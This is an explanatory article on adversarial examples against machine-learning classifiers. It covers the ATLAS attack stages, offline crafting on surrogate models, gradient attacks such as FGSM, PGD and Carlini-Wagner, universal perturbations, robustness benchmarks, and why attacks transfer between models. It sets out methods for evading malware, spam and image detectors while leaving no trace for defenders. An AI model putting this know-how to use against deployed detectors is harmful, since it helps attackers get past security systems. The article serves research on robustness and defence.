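# Crafting adversarial data against machine-learning models: offline preparation and transfer to deployed systems

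## What is adversarial data, and what does preparing an attack offline mean?

Adversarial data are inputs that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. Usually a person still sees the original content and doesn't notice the change. Researchers began studying the problem in the 2000s, when spammers were learning to word their messages to get past filters. It has since appeared in malware detection, face recognition, machine translation and road-sign recognition. An attacker can often prepare the input offline, using their own stand-in model, and interact with the real system only once the input is finished.

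*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the field its standard example. The researchers took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, labelled correctly, and added to each a faint pattern that looks like noise to a human eye. One photograph showed a school bus. The altered version still looks like a bus, but AlexNet labelled it an ostrich, as it did every other altered photograph in the set. Over 64 such images, the typical change to a pixel was about 0.65 per cent of the brightness range, less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The paper shows the added patterns at ten times their real strength to make them visible.

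### The basic terms

A classifier is a model that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. For an image, the input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and the classifier f returns a label f(x), such as "school bus". To choose the label, it computes a score for every label in the set and picks the one with the highest score. The loss, written L(x, y), is a single number computed from those scores that measures how badly they fit a given label y. It is close to zero when the model strongly favours y over all other labels, and large when it favours other labels instead.

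The gradient of the loss with respect to an input image gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that value changes slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the model's parameters until the loss comes down, holding the data fixed, whereas an attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the data. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and testing them one at a time would take that many runs of the model for a single small step, while one gradient computation covers them all.

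If attackers could change an image without limit, they could make a model answer "ostrich" by replacing the image with a picture of an ostrich. Attacks are therefore usually limited by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value. With ε set at 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel value that started at 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136. The budget is a rough substitute for requiring that a person not notice the change, and it is used largely because it is easy to compute with.

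In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer. If r is the change and y the correct label, the attacker wants f(x + r) ≠ y, and looks for it by raising L(x + r, y) while keeping every entry of r between −ε and ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one chosen wrong label t, so that f(x + r) = t, and lowers L(x + r, t) instead. The ostrich images came from a targeted attack. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, calls the two kinds error-generic and error-specific. Targeted attacks are harder because only one wrong label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on a model with a thousand labels can succeed with any of 999.

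Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed the outcome, f(x + r) = t, and searched for the smallest r that produced it while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Researchers who fix the budget report an attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that achieve the goal, while those who fix the outcome report how large a change was needed.

The target model is the one the attacker wants to fool. White-box access means having a model's parameters, and therefore its exact gradients, while black-box access means seeing at most its outputs. An attacker with only black-box access to the target can compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model, a stand-in they control completely, and hope that it also fools the target. If it does, the adversarial example has transferred.

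### The stages of an attack

*Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), or ATLAS, is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. The July 2026 version sorts the techniques under sixteen headings, roughly in the order of an operation, from reconnaissance to impact. Many of the headings come from ordinary network intrusion. Somebody who only wants to send a doctored picture to a public service doesn't need to gain a foothold in a network or steal passwords, so only five of the sixteen steps apply.

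The attacker begins by gathering information from research papers, preprints and company blogs, which often describe the type of model an organisation uses. MITRE points out that organisations often train an open-source architecture further on private data, so knowing the architecture helps an outsider build a more realistic surrogate. For a targeted attack, it also helps to know which labels the model can return, and documentation frequently lists them.

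The attacker next obtains a surrogate, which ATLAS calls a proxy model. The attacker can train one on data similar to the target's, download a pretrained one, or send the target many inputs and train a copy on its answers. The attacker then crafts the input on the surrogate.

The fourth step is to verify that the input works, either on an offline copy of the target or with a few queries (inputs sent to the target to see its answers). The attacker can then store an input that has worked once and use it when needed, so the preparation and the attack can happen at different times. A single check may also cover many targets if a manufacturer has shipped the same model in thousands of devices.

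The last step is to use the input, usually to get something past a detector. ATLAS also describes a slower use, in which an attacker feeds a system bad inputs until its owners lose confidence in it.

One of the catalogue's case studies follows most of this sequence. In 2020 Microsoft's AI red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, its cloud platform. The team obtained the model and its data, crafted evasive inputs offline, submitted them through an exposed interface to check that they worked, then replayed them to carry out the attack. It used no surrogate because it had the target model itself. Offline preparation and transfer often go together, but they are separate. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model works offline and doesn't need transfer, while one who builds a surrogate by querying the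 target relies on transfer but does much of the work online.

### What the defender can observe

Security monitoring covers log-ins, traffic and incoming requests on the defender's own machines, but offline crafting takes place on someone else's. An attacker can therefore discard ten thousand failed attempts on a surrogate model without creating an entry in any log the defender can read. MITRE's *AI Attack Staging*, the catalogue's entry for this phase, describes such techniques as "difficult to mitigate" for that reason.

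The other steps differ in how much they reveal to the target's owner. Reading a company's papers leaves no trace, while reading its website leaves a record of the visit. The owner can't see someone download a public model unless the owner hosts the file and can see who fetched it. Copying a model through its answers is much easier to detect, since it takes repeated queries that the owner can count, but researchers have done it successfully. MITRE records that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, copied commercial translation services through their public interfaces, then used the copy to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran flip words or drop sentences. In another recorded exercise, researchers at Silent Break Security built an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to write malicious messages that the real filter let through.

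Verification needs only a handful of queries, or none with an offline copy, and the attack may consist of one ordinary-looking request. Query limits can therefore hinder an attacker who copies the target or searches for a weakness by querying it, but they do very little against one who built a surrogate from public parts. In that case, the finished input is the first thing the defender sees, so any protection has to work on that input.

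Attackers who never query the target stay hidden while they prepare, but they don't know whether the input will work on it, and a failed attempt may expose them. Their chance of success depends on how often adversarial examples transfer from one model to another.

### Five ways of crafting the input

MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data* defines adversarial data as inputs modified so that they "cause the adversary's desired effect in the target model". The effect may be a wrong label, a missed detection, or a computation that wastes as much energy as possible. The change is usually small enough, or confined to a small enough area, that a person perceives the data as unmodified, but the definition does not require this. For example, a modified malicious file only has to keep working, because nobody inspects its raw bytes. ATLAS lists five ways to produce adversarial data.

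In white-box optimisation, the attacker has full access to the target model and computes the adversarial input directly on it. MITRE considers inputs made this way the most effective against that model.

Black-box optimisation also works on the target, but uses only its outputs. The attacker sends an input, looks at the result, adjusts the input and tries again. This requires far less access than the white-box method but many more queries, which the attacker has to send through an interface that the owner may be monitoring.

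In black-box transfer, the attacker optimises the adversarial example against one or more surrogate models instead of the target. According to MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, the example should also work on the target if the surrogates are close enough to it. The entry does not specify how close they must be, and much of the research on transfer is an attempt to find out.

Manual modification needs no gradients. A person guesses which parts of the input the model relies on and changes them by trial and error. Spammers do this when they misspell suspicious words or pad a message with innocent ones. It is the crudest of the five methods and the only one that MITRE rates as seen in real attacks.

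Inserting a backdoor trigger means adding a pattern to the input that sets off a prearranged response. It differs from the other four because the attacker has already tampered with the model, for instance by poisoning its training data, to plant the weakness that the trigger exploits. Adversarial examples in the narrower sense exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training, so an attacker can hope to find the same weaknesses in a model they have never tampered with.

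The July 2026 version of ATLAS lists all five under "Predictive AI", meaning models that classify or detect. It has separate entries for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text a language model processes, and for jailbreaks, which get a model to produce what its developers trained it to withhold. NIST (2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise places evasion and its transferability in its chapter on predictive AI. In practice the categories overlap. ATLAS's entry on jailbreaks includes methods that optimise a string of text by algorithm, similar to what Szegedy and colleagues did with pixels, and ATLAS lists surrogates as a tool against predictive, generative and agentic systems.

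### Origins

Two groups arrived at the modern form of the problem in 2013, one of them from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013 and later put online, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) asked how well malware detectors hold up against someone trying to evade them. Earlier work had dealt with linear classifiers and a few related types, but the paper's gradient-based method applied to any classifier with a smooth score, including neural networks.

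They described the attack as an optimisation problem. The detector computes a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker looks for the file x with the lowest score within a distance d_max of the original. A score just below zero would evade the detector, but the defender could then catch the file by shifting the threshold slightly, so the attacker does better to lower the score as far as the distance limit allows. This extra margin matters even more in transfer, where the attacker does not know the target's exact decision boundary.

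The paper compared two levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained detector. An attacker with limited knowledge knows which features the detector counts and which type of algorithm it uses, but doesn't have the trained model or its training data. This second attacker collects a separate set of files, trains a surrogate on them and minimises the surrogate's score instead of the detector's.

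The main experiment tested detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often certain structural keywords occurred in a file. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking it, so the attacks only increased the counts, and the distance limit was the maximum number of keywords added. The targets learned from 500 files and the surrogates from 100. Each detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of legitimate files. An attacker with perfect knowledge could get almost any malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that scores a file by a weighted sum of its counts, by adding five to ten keywords. Attacks that used only the surrogate succeeded nearly as often.

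Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, largely because the attack was failing. Their scores were almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled before making progress. Adding a term that drew each file towards the typical legitimate one got the search moving again, and far more of the altered files got past the networks.

The attacker with "limited knowledge" in this study still knew a lot about the target. The surrogate used the same features and type of algorithm as the target and was trained on the same kind of files. Its training labels came from the target, although the true labels worked about as well. Few attackers of a commercial service know that much. Still, the study showed that an attacker could evade a detector without having its parameters. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014),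 a follow-up from the same line of work, restated this result for support vector machines in general.

While studying what neural networks learn, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed on one network could also cause errors in another. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained separate networks on each, and tested adversarial examples from one network on the others. A network of the same design, trained on the other half of the data, got 5.9 per cent of them wrong, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of similar strength. This effect was small, but when they enlarged the same changes by somewhat more than half, the error rate rose to 43 per cent, while random noise of the larger size produced only 2.7 per cent. The direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size, and the direction carried over to a network trained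 on different images.

*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering transfer, and Papernot and colleagues with later finding it between neural networks and quite different algorithms, such as decision trees and logistic regression. The survey also ranks transfer by difficulty. Transfer between networks of the same design trained on different data is the easiest case, and transfer between networks of different designs is harder. The digits experiment does not fit that ranking well. A network of a different design, trained on the same half of the data as the surrogate, misclassified 26.2 per cent of the original examples and 98 per cent of the enlarged ones, so in that experiment changing the training data protected the target better than changing the design. These were small networks on a simple task, and the ranking may well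 hold elsewhere.

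## How is an adversarial example computed when the attacker has the model?

For an attacker who holds a model's parameters, an untargeted attack is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(x + r, y), with every entry of r between −ε and ε.

Every altered pixel must have a valid value. The attacker computes the example the same way whether the model is the real target or a surrogate.

With ε at 16 steps, each value in the image has up to 33 possible settings, so an attacker can't try every combination. Gradients still lead to a good solution quickly, and a model simple enough to solve by hand shows why.

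### Why tiny changes add up

A classifier might take 10,000 input values, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. For one set of values the total is 0.5, so the classifier outputs "yes".

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each weight has a size of 0.01, so each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and all 10,000 changes together lower it by 1.0. The total falls from 0.5 to −0.5, which flips the answer. On the usual pixel scale, 0.01 is about two and a half steps out of 255, and any change above 0.005 would have been enough.

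Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If the attacker raised or lowered each input at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.01, a fiftieth of the margin. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast between random and adversarial changes in their digit experiments.

The number of inputs matters just as much. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the attacker could shift the total by at most 0.01, which would not change the answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that for n inputs with an average weight of size m, a budget of ε can shift the score by ε × m × n. The combined effect therefore grows in proportion to n, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

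The original margin is small, even though the inputs are much larger than 0.01, because an ordinary image matches the signs of the weights only slightly and its large contributions mostly cancel. If half the weights were positive, an image that matched their signs perfectly, bright where the weight is positive and black where it is negative, would score 50. The attacker's changes are tiny, but they match the signs perfectly, so they add up. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message inside a picture).

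They also tested the argument on a logistic regression model, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of altered ones. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, which would be obvious in a photograph. The original digits are nearly pure black and white, however, so people can still read them after the change.

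### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss behaves almost as if it were. Write gᵢ for the gradient's entry at pixel value i. Close to x,

L(x + r, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ.

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. Each rᵢ appears in just one term, which means that the attacker can choose it without regard to the others. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. In one line,

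r = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the whole gradient and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs a single gradient computation. The method uses the whole budget on every pixel with a nonzero gradient, however little that pixel matters, because a limit on each pixel separately gives no reward for leaving one alone.

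With the same budget, a quarter of the brightness range, one of their neural networks misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered digits, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. Another network misclassified 87.15 per cent of altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also changed how GoogLeNet, a much larger network, classified a full-sized photograph, using a budget of about one step on the 8-bit pixel scale.

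Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Later measurements only partly support this explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from an image to its altered version crosses many such pieces, more than a line in a random direction does. The loss is therefore not strictly linear over that distance. However, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner measured the score of the attacker's chosen label along the lines from 1,000 digits and 1,000 small photographs to the adversarial examples they had made from them, and found that it changed almost linearly. Both findings can be true, since a path made of many short pieces is still nearly straight if the pieces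 have similar slopes. For an attacker, the gradient at the original image therefore gives a good first direction but becomes less reliable further away.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious improvement is to take several small steps and compute a fresh gradient after each one. Carlini and Wagner credit Kurakin and colleagues with introducing this version, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. One round of it is

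xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

Here xₖ is the altered image after k rounds and α is the step size, usually a fraction of ε. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which returns any value that has gone too far to the nearest permitted one. With a budget per pixel, this is simple clipping. If a pixel value started at 120 and the budget is 16, a step that takes it to 138 ends at 136. (The name says "descent" although the attacker is climbing, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

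The loss has many separate peaks within the permitted range, so a search may stop at a poor one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended far apart, with final changes roughly at right angles to one another, but they reached very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks. Their experiments could not rule out a rare, much higher peak, but suggested that an attacker would have trouble finding one using gradients.

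They also measured how much the extra steps strengthen the attack, using a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks. The network labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a 255-point scale, accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8 per cent under twenty. The single-step attack caused most of the drop, but testing with it alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

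### The smallest change that succeeds

Carlini and Wagner returned to the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, which searches for the smallest perturbation r that makes the model output the target label t. Gradient methods handle that condition badly because the label changes abruptly, with no gradual change beforehand to show how close an input is to the switch.

Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a number that measures how far the attack still has to go. Let Zᵢ be the model's raw score for label i, before it converts the scores into probabilities. They define

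h(x + r) = the highest Zᵢ among labels other than t, minus Z_t,

and count any negative result as zero. As long as another label is ahead, h is positive and falls smoothly as t catches up. The attacker then minimises a weighted sum,

distance(x, x + r) + c · h(x + r).

The weight c balances the two aims. If it is too small, the search stays near the original image and never reaches the chosen label, and if it is too large, the search reaches the label but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeatedly narrowed the range of values to look for the smallest c that still succeeds. They also tried seven versions of h, and the best gave results about three times as good as the worst.

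"Smallest" depends on how distance is measured, and they built an attack for each of three common measures. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, which ε limits. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, which combines all the changes. L0 is the number of pixels changed by any amount. In the 10,000-input example, an attacker minimising L∞ would alter every input by just over 0.005. An attacker minimising L0 could change only about fifty inputs, provided that each could move across its full range from 0 to 1.

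The changes could be very small. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a Google image classifier, misclassify full-sized photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a single step on the 0 to 255 scale. Rounding changes this small to whole pixel values can damage the attack, so they rounded first and then adjusted individual pixels where necessary to restore it.

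They tested the new attacks mainly against defensive distillation, a defence in which a developer trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the new attacks succeeded on every image tested. The defence had stopped particular search methods without removing the adversarial examples, much as flat scores had stalled the early attacks on PDF detectors. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

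The attacker can also use the same formula to require label t to win by a chosen margin. A larger margin requires a larger change to the input, but the resulting example is less likely to fail on a slightly different model. Carlini and Wagner computed such high-confidence examples on an undefended network, and the examples also fooled the distilled network.

### One perturbation for many images

All these methods compute a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single vector v, within the budget, can change the model's answer when added to most natural images. Such a vector is called a universal perturbation. An attacker can compute v before knowing which image they will need to alter, and then only has to add it to that image.

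The algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a collection of images one at a time. For each image x, if the model already labels x + v differently from x, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would push x + v across the decision boundary, adds that change to v, and brings v back within the size limit. It repeats the whole pass until adding v changes the model's label for the desired share of the images.

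Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each pattern from 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others, with a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. Across six networks, the patterns changed between 77.8 and 93.7 per cent of the labels on the new images. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the thousand labels, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of unseen images. These figures count any change of label, even on images the network had already got wrong, so they aren't quite error rates.

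The altered images mostly ended up in a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from almost any image. The patterns are not unique, since shuffling the images and rerunning the algorithm produced others that looked similar but had little numerical overlap. A network trained to resist one pattern may therefore remain vulnerable to others. After the researchers retrained one network on a pool of ten patterns, a new pattern computed against it still changed 76.2 per cent of labels, down from 93.7 per cent before retraining.

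### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A weak attack makes any model look robust, so researchers needed a common test. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two frequent causes of failure in ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size, which is rarely right for the whole search. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the model gives its answer a probability close to 1. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant pushes that probability towards 1 without changing any answers. On one published defence, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant. The same attack then found far more errors.

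Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and has no settings for the tester to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a loss based on the gap between the correct label's score and its closest rival's, divided by another gap between scores so that rescaling the model's scores has no effect. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 altered versions of an image using only the model's outputs. It needs no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it merely by making gradients useless. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly after all four attacks.

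Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest attack possible.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, and lists the lowest figure anyone has found as the "best known" robust accuracy. Its main table covers untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 steps out of 255. In April 2026 the top entry scored 93.68 per cent on unaltered images and 73.71 per cent under attack. An ordinary network in the same table scored 94.78 per cent on unaltered images and 0.0 per cent under attack.

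The second entry, a modified version of the first called MeanSparse, scored higher on AutoAttack alone, at 75.28 per cent, but a stronger attack adapted to its added component lowered this to 73.10 per cent. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) uses AutoAttack scores and so names MeanSparse the most robust. It reports an average of 53.44 per cent on the same measure across the 98 defended models in the table. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 73.71 per cent model first. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the best entry on RobustBench reached only 42.66 per cent.

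Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the leading model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on attacked images, using 300 million synthetic pictures, and estimated how much further the same approach could go. They project that accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. In a small study, human volunteers also reached only about 90 per cent, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original label. The model is marked wrong on those images even though its answer may be reasonable. The budget limits how much each pixel can change, but it can't guarantee that the picture still shows the same thing, particularly in images this small.

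### Why success on one model does not predict success on another

If any permitted change fools a model, a perfect white-box search on that model will find one. The search also covers any adversarial example computed on another model under the same limits on the change. A white-box attack on the target will therefore succeed at least as often as a transfer attack, as long as its search is good.

Mądry and colleagues compared direct and transferred attacks on their defended CIFAR-10 network, which classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Seven rounds of PGD on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0 per cent. The same attack computed on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2 per cent. When they computed the attack on a copy that had undergone only ordinary training, accuracy fell only to 86.0 per cent.

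Searching the target model directly can miss adversarial examples, and examples computed on another model occasionally succeed where the direct search fails. One defended network on RobustBench kept 71.28 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 64.20 per cent once testers added examples computed with the gradients of the older model from which it was built.

An attacker preparing offline usually doesn't know the upper limit on the target's error rate. They know only the success rate on their surrogate, and the target's error rate can be higher or lower. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16 steps out of 255. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified.

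| Network tested | Fast gradient sign method (one step) | Iterative version (ten steps) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, used to compute the attack | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 |

The ten-step attack fools ResNet-50, the surrogate, almost every time but is much weaker on the other networks. The one-step attack succeeds half as often on ResNet-50 but does better than the ten-step attack on every other network in the table, and it fools VGG-16 more often than it fools ResNet-50. The measure counts every wrong answer, including any that a network would have given without the attack, so small differences between networks mean little. An attacker who chose between the two methods by their success on the surrogate would have picked the worse one for transfer. Researchers have since changed the iterative method,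 for instance by adding momentum, to make it transfer better.

A change that is certain to work on the 10,000-input classifier can fail on another model. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size and the same margin of 0.5, but its weights agree in sign with the first classifier's on only 60 per cent of the inputs. Of the attacker's changes, 6,000 lower the total and 4,000 raise it. The net shift is 2,000 × 0.0001 = 0.2, which is less than the margin, so the answer does not change. The same change would flip the answer only if the two models agreed on more than 75 per cent of the signs, and the attacker cannot determine whether they do from any measurement of the first model.

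## Why does an input made for one model fool another?

Two networks trained separately on the same task end up with different parameters, so it isn't obvious why a change computed from one network's gradients should affect the other. Researchers have offered several mostly compatible explanations, but none accounts for all the experimental findings.

### How much agreement is enough

The example of two linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs extends to any level of agreement. If their weights agree in sign on a share p of the inputs, an attacker who changes every input by 0.01 to suit the surrogate lowers the target's total on that share and raises it on the rest. All the changes together are worth 1.0, so the target's total falls by

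p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

If the signs agree only by chance, p is 50 per cent and the total does not change. Setting 2p − 1 equal to the margin of 0.5 gives the threshold of 75 per cent. If the attacker doubles the budget to 0.02, the fall also doubles, so p only has to exceed 62.5 per cent.

For n inputs with weights of size m, the fall is ε × m × n × (2p − 1), so more inputs or a larger budget would lower the required agreement. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with the same weight size and margin and a budget of 16 steps out of 255, the models would have to agree on only about 50.3 per cent of the signs. The required agreement may well be higher, because the margin may grow with the number of inputs. Still, the estimate suggests that two models with little in common can share adversarial examples.

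A change that only just fools the surrogate is unlikely to transfer to the target. If the models agree on 70 per cent of the signs, changing each input by 0.005 flips the surrogate's answer, but flipping the target's takes a change of 0.0125, two and a half times as much. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar effect with handwritten digits, where larger changes transferred far more often.

### Similar linear behaviour

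Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the signs agree because neural networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Different samples of the data produce roughly the same linear classifier, because a method that generalises has to find weights that also work on new examples. A change that works against one network's weights then also works against another's. The networks need not match closely, since any change that has a positive dot product with the gradient of the target's loss will raise that loss if the change is large enough.

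If this is right, models that misclassify the same adversarial example should often give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by computing adversarial examples on a digit-reading network and giving them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. The second recognises a digit only when it lies close to a stored pattern, so it behaves much less linearly. When the original network and a simpler model both misclassified an example, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the original network 84.6 per cent of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. Guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11 per cent. They accepted that linear behaviour did not account for all the errors that transferred.

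The explanation fits larger networks less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The networks' gradients were almost perpendicular, which in the linear example would mean that only about half the signs agreed. Yet untargeted adversarial examples computed on one network fooled another between 61 and 95 per cent of the time. The changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 steps out of 255, more than a budget of 16 allows. With changes that large, agreement on slightly more than half the signs may have been enough, as in the 50.3 per cent calculation.

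Targeted attacks are harder to reconcile with the linear view. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples computed on a single network with existing methods almost never made another network output the attacker's chosen label. If all the networks closely resembled one linear classifier, the chosen label should have transferred much more often.

### Nearby decision boundaries

A model's decision boundary is the set of points at which its answer changes. Liu and colleagues found that the boundaries of their five networks lined up well even though their gradients did not. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how close such boundaries are for three handwritten-digit classifiers: a linear classifier, a support vector machine and a neural network.

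In one experiment, each test digit was moved in a straight line until it crossed each model's decision boundary, the point where the model changed its answer. The directions tested were an adversarial one, one towards the nearest digit of another class, and a random one. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the boundary. An attacker who slightly overshoots the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's. The main exception was the support vector machine as surrogate, where the gaps in adversarial directions were much larger.

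The boundaries stayed close even when the target had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples to resist them. The average gap in the adversarial direction grew from 0.32 to 0.63, measured as straight-line distance. Adding the 1.64 needed to reach the surrogate's boundary gives 2.27, well within the attacker's limit of 5. Later forms of adversarial training have protected models much better than this early one.

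Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many perpendicular directions an attacker could change an input in and still fool the model. If a change needs only a fraction α of the effect that an equally large change along the gradient would have, there can be up to 1/α² such directions, or 36 when α is one sixth. For one fully connected digit network, they found 44 directions on average, 25 of which also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the second network 89 per cent of the time. For convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, they found 15 directions on average. Only about two of these transferred, but random mixtures still fooled the target 63 per cent of the time.

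These measurements show how close the boundaries are, but not why. The data may be part of the reason. Tramèr and colleagues shifted each 3 and 7 towards the other class using the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which can be computed without a model. People could still read the shifted digits, but accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent for a linear classifier, from 99.3 to 43 per cent for a fully connected network, and from 99.9 to 76 per cent for a convolutional network.

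They also built a task on which transfer failed. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and matching signs in every image of a 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative on its own, but a quadratic model can use it perfectly, because it multiplies pixels together. Before the alteration, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60 per cent of the time. Afterwards, small changes could still fool either model, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other. Two models can therefore both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples, although real photographs may not contain such a simple pattern.

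Whether a particular example transfers also depends partly on chance. Experiments in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) showed that random choices during training can move a model's boundary enough to change the outcome. Knowing that two models' boundaries are close on average is therefore more useful to an attacker with a thousand images than to one with a single image and one attempt.

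### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial changes manipulate real information in the data. They define a feature as any number computed from an input, such as how furry an image looks. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f with an average of zero is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning the feature tends to point to the correct label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input.

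A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its meaning with a change that people barely notice. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so a model will learn non-robust features along with robust ones such as ears and tails. Two models trained on similar data will learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses them in the surrogate will reverse them in the target too.

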